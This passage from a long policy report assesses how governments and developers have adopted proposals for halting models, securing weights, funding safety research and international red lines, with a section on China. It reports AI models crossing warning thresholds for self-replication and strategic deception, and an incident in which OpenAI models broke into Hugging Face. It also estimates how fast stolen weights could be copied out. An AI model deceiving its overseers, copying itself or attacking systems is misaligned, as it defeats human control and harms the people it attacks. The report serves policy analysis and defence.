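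In military use, the United States has moved partly in the opposite direction. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their political statement has no legal force. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a national-security supply-chain risk for refusing to drop its ban on using Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Gulf Times' *Anthropic has strong case against Pentagon blacklisting*. A presidential memorandum of 5 June requires AI for national security to be "steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. This wording describes the system's design but doesn't specify which decisions a human must make.

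### Security against state-level hackers

The power to halt a model is useful only while its developer controls every copy. If a foreign intelligence service steals the weights, it can run the model without safeguards, and ordering the developer to halt the model will not stop it.

RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of five security levels in 2024. Level 3 should stop most criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national-security agencies. The scientists' phrase "robust to state-level hackers" corresponds to levels 4 and 5.

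One defence limits how fast data can leave the building. A model with 400 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, occupies 800 gigabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in

6.4 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 6,400 seconds,

which is less than two hours. If the company capped outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights at a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take more than a week, and the security team would have a fair chance of noticing. A state could still bribe an employee to raise the cap, which is why the higher levels also demand protection against insiders.

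No law in these jurisdictions requires developers to protect model weights against theft by state-level attackers. California makes large developers describe how they secure unreleased weights but sets no minimum standard. The AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and signatories of the EU code must specify which attackers they aim to stop, including non-state groups and insiders. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights.

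The developers' own documents mostly stop short of the standard too:

- **Anthropic** designed its ASL-3 protections, as it defined them in May 2025, to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. It expressly excluded state programmes that single the company out.
- **xAI** claimed in August 2025 that its security could stop a "motivated non-state actor".
- **Google DeepMind** recommends roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are recommendations for future models, not descriptions of its present defences.
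- **Meta** promised for its most dangerous category only the protection that is technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run, mainly to secure the next model's weights, suggests that it did not think its protections were sufficient for that model. A law requiring level 5 security immediately might therefore stop frontier development altogether, which is a reason to tie the duty to a capability threshold and to start building the defences before it applies. The memorandum of 5 June is a small step in this direction. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, and offers companies technical help, but sets no security standard for them.

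### The case for and against licensing

Amodei bases his proposal on aviation, where a new aircraft must pass technical inspections before it carries passengers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research) and an agency that can block or withdraw a model that fails. The June episode supports checking models before release, because Fable 5 had been public for three days when the government acted, and customers who had built it into their work lost it overnight. A review in May could have raised the same concern without disrupting any users.

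The aviation analogy is weak because inspectors know what makes a wing safe, while nobody has an agreed test for a safe model. Anthropic and several partners have begun to draft a scale for jailbreaks that would score each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. The scale could give officials a published standard, but the industry should not write it alone.

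Opponents of licensing worry most about political power. The James Madison Institute argues that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, which may be useful at first but later include control over what a model may say. Anthropic's promises of 30 June make this fear more credible, even though most safety researchers would welcome their content. But the danger is greatest when no statute defines the power. A statute can require published reasons, a deadline and a prompt hearing before a judge, none of which Anthropic had in June. Rozenshtein agrees and wants Congress to set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off.

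Licensing could also protect established companies from competition. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to an approval process designed by makers of patented drugs and so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Developers who publish their models' weights would suffer most, since they cannot recall a model that later fails a test. Limiting licences to the few most capable systems, as the scientists proposed, would exempt most small companies but not a well-funded newcomer building such a system.

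Enforcement is also difficult. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that export controls depend on physical chokepoints, which software lacks. This is a strong argument against controlling access by nationality, but a weaker one against licensing development, because training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that officials can find. Foreign developers would remain outside the licensing system, and RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American restrictions could shift sales to Chinese rivals.

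These arguments support a narrow statutory power to halt models, rather than a general licence or continued improvisation. The United States has shown that it can stop a model quickly, but not that it can do so under a known rule. The European Union has such a rule but has not yet shown that it can act quickly.

### Scores

| | Licensing | Power to halt | Limits on autonomy | Access controls | State-level security |
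|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Pending, partial | Reversed, partial; bills pending, partial | Voluntary, nominal | Reversed, partial | Voluntary, nominal |
| European Union | Not attempted | Binding and in force, partial | Binding and in force, partial | Binding and in force, partial | Binding and in force, partial |
| Britain | Not attempted | Not attempted | Binding and in force, partial | Not attempted | Voluntary, nominal |

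The US rating for the power to halt covers only the directive. The Commerce Department still claims the underlying power and could use it again within a day. On security, California is rated "binding and in force" with a nominal match, while New York and Illinois are rated "pending", also with a nominal match. None of the three states has tried to introduce licensing or a power to halt. The developers' own security commitments are rated "voluntary" with a partial match.

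## One-third of research budgets for safety

Halting a dangerous model gives researchers time, but they still have to work out how to make it safe. Bengio, Song and colleagues therefore called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. No government or leading developer has publicly accepted that target.

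The scientists argued that larger models and more computing power would not solve these problems by themselves, and that comparatively few people had worked on them. They admitted that nobody knew whether research could succeed in time. They described the one-third share as comparable to "funding for AI capabilities" and did not derive it from an estimate of what the work would cost. The first statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023, calls for the same one-third from developers and for governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least that proportion.

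### What would count as safety research

The 2024 paper lists nine research areas that the money should support. Some are clearly about extreme risks, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. Others are much broader, including robustness in new situations, bias reduction, and defences against cyberattacks and influence operations. A company could therefore count much of its ordinary product work as safety research, such as stopping a programming assistant from inventing functions that don't exist, which makes it both more honest and easier to sell.

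Safety research has often had commercial value. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make AI follow human intentions. The technique then helped make ChatGPT a successful product.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose counting computing as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. They concede that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases.

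Whether a company meets the one-third target can depend on the rule for counting research that serves both safety and capabilities. Suppose 60% of a developer's research is purely about capabilities, 34% serves both purposes and 6% is purely about safety. The safety share is 6% under Dean and Larsen's rule, but 40% if the developer counts everything that helps safety.

Adding "ethical use" makes the total even harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) treats safety, fairness, privacy and transparency as separate dimensions of responsible AI, each with its own measurement problems. It also cites studies in which training that improved one dimension consistently made others worse. If a company spread a third of its budget across all of them, some of the work could undo gains made elsewhere.

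### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The closest any leading developer has come to a spending target is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, more than three months before the first version of the scientists' paper. The company set up a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Goldman (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month, half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised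 billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary of a later *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share of computing power at 1–2%.

OpenAI's terms were too vague to enforce. According to Quartz, one of Fortune's sources said the company had never settled whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. In the summer of 2024, Sam Altman described the commitment as covering safety efforts across the whole company. The original announcement had presented the computing power together with the new team, and critics accused OpenAI of redefining its promise. The company might have kept the promise under Altman's broader description, but outsiders would need to know which projects it counted to check.

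The base of the pledge was another weakness, because it was fixed at what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose the company's computing power tripled every year. By the fourth year it would have 27 times as much, and an annual allocation of 5% of the 2023 amount would be

5% ÷ 27 ≈ 0.2%

of the total. A third of each year's budget, by contrast, would grow with the company.

### What companies disclose

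The best recent figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power.

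This is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week, which might have been unusual. It also measures computing, not money. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make later estimates more reliable.

To reach one-third, Anthropic would need to multiply its safety computing by more than five. If its total research computing stayed the same, the share for everything else would fall from 94% to about 67%, a cut of 29%. Few companies would accept that while their competitors carried on as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October share prospectus as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. But a prospectus is written to reassure investors, and Anthropic's training delays that autumn are evidence that it will bear some of those costs.

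Anthropic's prospectus gives limited information about safety spending. It lists $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is not a research budget, so taking 6% of it would not give Anthropic's safety budget.

Staff counts are easier to collect but can mislead. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, estimated that the number of people working on the safety of highly advanced AI there had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count left out people who worked on the safety of current products, many of whom the scientists' definition would include.

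Headcount can also make a company look more generous than it is. Suppose 20% of a developer's researchers work on safety but use only 6% of its research computing. If it spends $500 million on researchers' pay and $4.5 billion on computing, safety receives

(0.20 × $500 million) + (0.06 × $4.5 billion) = $370 million,

or 7.4% of the $5 billion total. The company could truthfully advertise the 20%.

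### What a third would mean for OpenAI

OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. The figures come from audited accounts that Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* first reported and the *Financial Times* verified. One-third of the 2025 amount is

$19.18 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $6.4 billion.

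OpenAI has not published a comparable figure for safety. If it had spent the 6% that Anthropic later reported for computing, safety would have received about $1.15 billion, roughly $5.2 billion short of one-third. At the 2% reported for the Superalignment team, the shortfall would be about $6 billion.

OpenAI could have met the target without shrinking its other research. After setting aside a third for safety, it would still have had $12.8 billion, 64% more than its entire research budget the year before. But it would have had to grow more slowly, which is a serious commercial sacrifice in an industry where leading companies are a few months apart.

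It is less certain that safety researchers could have used so much money well. The field was small, and a sudden rise of several billion dollars would have encouraged managers to relabel existing projects as safety research. Much of the money could have been spent on computing, for example to run far longer tests of dangerous capabilities or to have AI systems monitor other AI systems. A gradual increase would probably have wasted less, but the scientists did not propose a timetable.

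### The share of publications

The 2024 paper put safety's share of AI publications at 1–3%. A later count by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, found about 2% for work published between 2018 and 2023. The number of safety papers had grown quickly, but so had the number of AI papers overall.

That count ends before the scientists made their request in *Science*, so it can't show whether researchers responded. It also leaves out work that companies keep private or publish only as blog posts and model reports, and it weights a short theoretical paper the same as an experiment that cost millions.

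### Public funding

Governments have paid for safety research through several programmes, in addition to the running costs of their safety institutes.

| Funder | Programme | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safeguarded AI, on mathematical guarantees of safety | £59 million, announced in 2024 |
| Britain | The Alignment Project | £15 million in July 2025, raised to £27 million by February 2026, including money from partners |
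| Britain | Grants for research on systemic AI safety | £8.5 million, announced in May 2024 |
| United States | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run by the National Science Foundation (NSF) with private donors | $10.9 million in first awards, 2023 |
| United States | Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society | $20 million over five years from 2023 |
| European Union | ELSA, a research network on secure and safe AI | About €7.5 million over three years from 2022 |
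| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 |

Britain has the most substantial set of programmes. Bengio became scientific director of one, Safeguarded AI, in 2024. The AI Security Institute leads another, the Alignment Project, whose £27 million comes from the state, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Canada's 2024 budget put C$2.4 billion into AI, including C$50 million, or about 2%, for its safety institute. A third would have been C$800 million, sixteen times the institute's funding. The comparison with the target is rough because most of the package was for computing infrastructure rather than research grants, so safety's share of research funding was higher than 2%.

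In the United States, civilian agencies spent roughly $3 billion a year on AI research in the mid-2020s, so a third would be about $1 billion. The two American programmes in the table are far below that. Defence agencies and other NSF grants also support relevant work, but nobody publishes a separate total for it. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness without specifying an amount. The European Commission aims to invest about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes. ELSA cost about €2.5 million a year, but the Commission also funds many projects on "trustworthy" AI, which only partly overlap with the scientists' list.

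The scientists also suggested prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated standard. The US defence research agency DARPA offered $29.5 million in prizes between 2023 and 2025 for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The contest falls under the paper's heading of resilience, although DARPA announced it before the paper came out.

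### Enforcing a minimum share

Interest in a compulsory minimum revived in 2026, mostly in terms of computing power. That August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The plan would require companies to devote a minimum share of their total computing power to safety research or donate it to outside safety groups. The share would start at about 5% and rise to perhaps 25%.

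The paper predicts that regulators would struggle to separate safety work from capability work, because companies know more about their own projects and most projects involve both. It proposes instead that companies be required to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company would then have little reason to secretly use the computing set aside for safety to improve its models, since it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Publication could also make the research less useful, because a company might keep its newest algorithms out of the experiments to avoid revealing them.

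The higher floor would be much more demanding than the scientists' request. The plan also reserves 70% of computing for customers. With 25% for safety, only 5% would remain for capability research, so safety would receive

25 ÷ 30 ≈ 83%

of the computing not used for customers. One-third of that remainder would be just 10% of the total.

Dean and Larsen would start with disclosure. Companies would log their computing, publish every two weeks how they divided it, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen safety or other non-capability projects. An outside auditor would check these reports. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditor. If that means six percentage points, an auditor could distinguish a company devoting one-third of its computing to safety from one devoting 10%, but could hardly enforce a 5% minimum.

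A fixed share also raises an economic objection, because nobody knows in advance how much each extra hour of computing will improve safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving computing from capability research to safety research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also prolongs exposure to existing dangers and delays better services. Moving it from customers instead leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

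In Gan's main scenario, spending more on safety early, at customers' expense, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These numbers depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they are not forecasts. A more useful finding for the one-third target is that committing to a constant share before knowing how productive the research will be has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities, as much of what companies now call safety research does.

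### Scores

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union sets a minimum share of research budgets for safety or requires companies to disclose the share they spend on it. Signatories of the EU code of practice promise "appropriate" resources for managing systemic risk, including staff, money and computing, but the code gives no percentage. California's SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster for safe and ethical AI research, but the cluster depends on money the legislature has yet to provide.

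| | Adoption score | Match |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reversed | Partial: a stated share for safety, but below a third and of computing only |
| Anthropic | Not attempted | None: it discloses a share but has not promised one |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not attempted | None |
| Britain, United States, Canada | Voluntary | Nominal: grants for safety research, with no target share |
| European Union | Voluntary | Nominal: grants, and a promise of "appropriate" resources in the code |
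| California | Pending | Nominal: a planned computing cluster without a budget |
| New York, Illinois | Not attempted | None |

OpenAI would dispute its score because it says the 20% applies to the whole company. The score is based on the original plan, which ended when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team.

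## Uptake in China

In August 2023, China began vetting AI chatbots before their release. The scientists published the first version of their paper two months later. The vetting is compulsory, as they wanted, but it mainly looks for forbidden content. Chinese institutions have since written about models that copy themselves or escape human control, mostly in documents that don't bind developers.

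### The Chinese co-authors

Four of the paper's twenty-five authors worked at Chinese universities. The most prestigious is Andrew Yao, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of AI. Three weeks after the paper appeared in *Science*, President Xi Jinping wrote to Yao to praise his twenty years of teaching. The letter was about education and research, so it shows Yao's standing but not that Xi shares his view of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Qiqi Gao, a political scientist, was at the East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai.

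Lan Xue has the most direct official role. Since 2019 he has chaired an expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI governance. The committee's first set of principles, issued that year, included making AI safe and controllable. He also directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. All four can advise officials but cannot make rules.

Xue's institute helped produce a Chinese translation of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, printed beside the English. The translation leaves out whistleblower protection and incident reporting from the sentence on what regulators should mandate. In the recommendation that governments be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, it replaces "license" with the much vaguer "manage" (管理).

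Carelessness is a more likely explanation than political caution for the omissions from the translation. The translators also dropped harmless words, such as the remark about billion-dollar supercomputers, and kept a passage on pervasive surveillance that a censor would have had more reason to cut. They also kept the automatic triggers, the one-third budget share and the power to halt development.

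### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Participants asked governments to monitor large data centres, require independent audits and register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. Operators would have to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. Bengio wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems, as quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

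The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, defined the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
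- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to do any of these things.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, although the damage may not have been serious enough.

In Venice that September, participants turned to enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. They wanted states to agree on emergency measures, such as registering models and disclosing incidents, and to fund independent research on safety and on ways to verify one another's promises. The statement printed in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* would require developers to show the authorities that their models would not cross the red lines.

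Participants at the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 repeated the call for safety assurances before deployment. They also asked for red lines that countries could verify, and for investment in systems that are safe by design. The Ditchley participants had asked for shutdown procedures almost two years earlier, although Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes the Shanghai Consensus, which came out of the July meeting, as the first global call to keep AI under human control.

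A fifth meeting, in London in 2026, focused on misuse. Participants signed a declaration predicting that within a year, people with minimal technical skill would gain some of a state's hacking abilities, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They asked governments to coordinate against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, protect critical infrastructure, strengthen safeguards on frontier models and improve testing. These requests are narrower than the earlier ones, but rival governments may find them easier to accept because criminals threaten them all.

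During the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement by FAR.AI, a research group involved in the dialogues. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with officials in July 2025. Both accounts come from organisations that promote such exchanges, and neither shows what the officials did afterwards.

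### What Chinese institutions adopted

| Measure | Date | Binds developers? | Main concern | Echo of the dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of generative AI services | August 2023 | Yes | Content and social stability | None; it came first |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | Content, security and loss of control | Strong on self-replication and power |
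| Industry safety commitments | December 2024 | No | Testing, data and infrastructure security | Weak |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | February 2025 | No | Research and diplomacy, including extreme risks | Mainly through shared members |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | No | Misuse and loss of control | Strongest: uses red lines |
| Cybersecurity incident-reporting rules | November 2025 | Yes | Network failures and data leaks | Same subject, different wording |
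| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | No new AI safety duty | AI development and state supervision | None |
| Five-year plan for 2026–2030 | March 2026 | No; it directs officials | Growth, with some governance | None specific |

The filing system has had the largest effect on companies. Providers must assess the safety of any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the process. Models that a company uses only internally, including any unreleased frontier models, are exempt.

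The technical document that guides these assessments lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". In one test, evaluators check answers to at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A model could therefore pass with

1,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 100

unacceptable answers. That may be a reasonable tolerance for rude or misleading replies, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could cause a catastrophe. Like xAI's limit on forbidden answers, the test also measures only how well the safeguards work.

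The same February 2024 document briefly tells providers to pay attention to AI that may deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It came out shortly before the Beijing dialogue, so Chinese standards officials were using some of these ideas before the scientists wrote their red lines.

The incident rules cover network operators in general. An ordinary operator must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four hours, and one criterion for "serious" is a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). By comparison, California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. If a Chinese company's model broke into another firm's servers and caused a loss above the 5 million yuan threshold, the victim would have to report it, but the developer's duty would be less clear. An incident in which a model only deceived its developer would probably not qualify. A national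 emergency plan from February 2025 also lists AI safety incidents. This fits the Venice call for preparedness, but the plan does not give developers a detailed reporting duty.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on the same day as California's SB 53, but the Chinese law's new article on AI mostly gives duties to the state. These are to support research and computing, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan similarly called for better AI laws and ethical guidelines but set no test that a model must pass.

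China's courts have come closer to the 2024 paper's recommendation on liability. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on 7 September 2026, covering deepfakes, voice cloning and false answers under existing laws. Victims of generative software must show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, as reported by Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the duty of care of developers and providers increases relative to that of users as a system becomes more autonomous. This principle is consistent with the scientists' recommendation that companies be held responsible for systems they cannot predict, though the guidance mainly concerns everyday harms.

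### Frameworks on loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee on cybersecurity, is the clearest official text on loss of control. Its 2024 version describes a future risk that AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Two of these behaviors, self-replication and power-seeking, were the first two Beijing red lines. The 2025 version added a principle on preventing loss of control, warned about weapons knowledge and suggested grading risks partly by a system's capability.

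Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports a third version in September 2026 that extends to AI agents and open-source models. Mills describes it as mandating controls, but the two earlier versions were guidance, with no penalties of their own. Enforcement has had other priorities. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's stricter enforcement to labelling requirements for AI-generated content and rules for particular sectors.

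Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. The commitments resemble parts of the Seoul commitments, but they don't require a company to define an intolerable level of risk or to stop if it reaches that level.

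The China AI Safety and Development Association presented itself to foreign governments in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to their safety institutes. It connects existing organisations, including Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, instead of building a large laboratory. This gives the co-authors a channel into Chinese policy and diplomacy, but the association cannot demand access to a model. The internet regulator can keep a service off the market, but it concentrates on content.

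The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is the Chinese document closest to the scientists' proposals. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as thresholds for intolerable risk. A developer whose model crosses a yellow line should strengthen its safeguards and limit deployment, and one whose model crosses a red line should suspend deployment, development or both. These amount to if-then commitments, but companies are not required to follow them.

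### What Chinese developers publish

The Shanghai laboratory tested its framework on Chinese and foreign models in 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or strategic deception, and most models crossed it for persuasion. The researchers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. They published their methods and results, so outsiders can dispute where they set the lines.

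China's commercial developers publish much less. DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature* on its R1 model included tests of harmful answers and jailbreaks, but it did not establish whether the model could copy itself or help build a weapon. None of the twelve safety frameworks that METR counted that December came from a Chinese company. In that month's AI Safety Index, Z.ai scored 1.12 out of 4, DeepSeek 1.02 and Alibaba Cloud 0.98, close to the scores of Meta and xAI. The companies may do more testing in private than these scores reflect, but the public can't judge it.

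Several leading Chinese developers also release their models' weights, which puts downloaded copies beyond the regulator's reach if a test has missed a danger.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but reached no agreement. The talks of September 2026 were the first AI dialogue between the countries under President Trump, though Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls them the first ever. They were held during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

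Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their published wording was almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)).

The Hugging Face breach shows why such a channel could be valuable. OpenAI disclosed its responsibility eight days after the attack ended. If a Chinese model had done this to an American company, officials in Washington might have spent those days suspecting an attack by the Chinese state. A prompt message could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, provided the Chinese government itself knew about the incident.

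In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for the next round to define "major risk" and settle which incidents countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also quoted the California state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813 and suggested that his state could start cooperating before the federal government did.

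US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be useful preparation for the international agreements the scientists wanted, though it would not commit either country to using the methods shared.

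Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, the Chinese state news agency's account does not mention a military agreement (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). It reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

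Trump told the same gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days earlier.

### Convergence or positioning

People who see real convergence can point to Xi's call at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 for countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The translation is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American research group that wants international limits on AI. DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion among China specialists at Stanford, identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

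The specialists doubted that Xi meant the same thing by human control as AI safety researchers do. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had defined the term broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power. A government could pursue that aim by restricting chatbots in schools, without testing whether a model resists being shut down. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, a distinction closer to the categories of the 2025 Governance Framework than to the language of the dialogues. His speechwriters may have drawn on Chinese officials' work, though those officials may have learned from scientists earlier.

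China's support for AI safety could be diplomatic positioning, since it serves China's interests. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to a UN panel's figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). With a fifth of its rival's computing power, China may gain from limits that slow both countries. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. When a journalist asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive small circles", as reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026). Supporting safety helps China present itself as the more cooperative power,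 especially while Trump rejects global rules.

The convergence among scientists and some standards officials reflects sincere concern, even though it also brings diplomatic advantage. The February 2024 warning about deception and self-replication appeared in a compliance document for Chinese companies, which was unlikely to be meant to impress foreigners. The researchers at the Shanghai laboratory also did technical work that diplomacy did not require.

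There is less evidence that China's leaders will make sacrifices to reduce AI risk. China already has a regulator that reviews services before release, so it could add tests for hacking, weapons and self-replication more easily than the United States could create a new agency. Making such tests compulsory for Chinese developers, including those that publish model weights, would greatly weaken the theory that China's support for AI safety is positioning. So far the regulator has used its compulsory powers mainly for content, data and conventional cybersecurity.

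### Scores

| Request | Main Chinese measure | Adoption score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert national institutions | Internet regulator; safety association | Binding and in force | Partial: authority and expertise on extreme risks are in different bodies |
| Whistleblower protection | No specific measure for AI developers' staff | Not attempted | None |
| Incident reporting | Cybersecurity reporting rules | Binding and in force | Partial: may miss deception and escapes without damage |
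| Registration | Filing of public AI services | Binding and in force | Partial: omits internal models |
| Monitoring of supercomputers | No specific safety measure | Not attempted | None |
| Outside auditors | Official review before release | Binding and in force | Partial: outsiders see the service late and look mainly at content |
| Safety cases | Provider's safety assessment | Binding and in force | Nominal: the provider must show compliance, mainly on content |
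| Liability | Supreme People's Court guidance under existing law | Binding and in force | Partial: concentrates on everyday harms |
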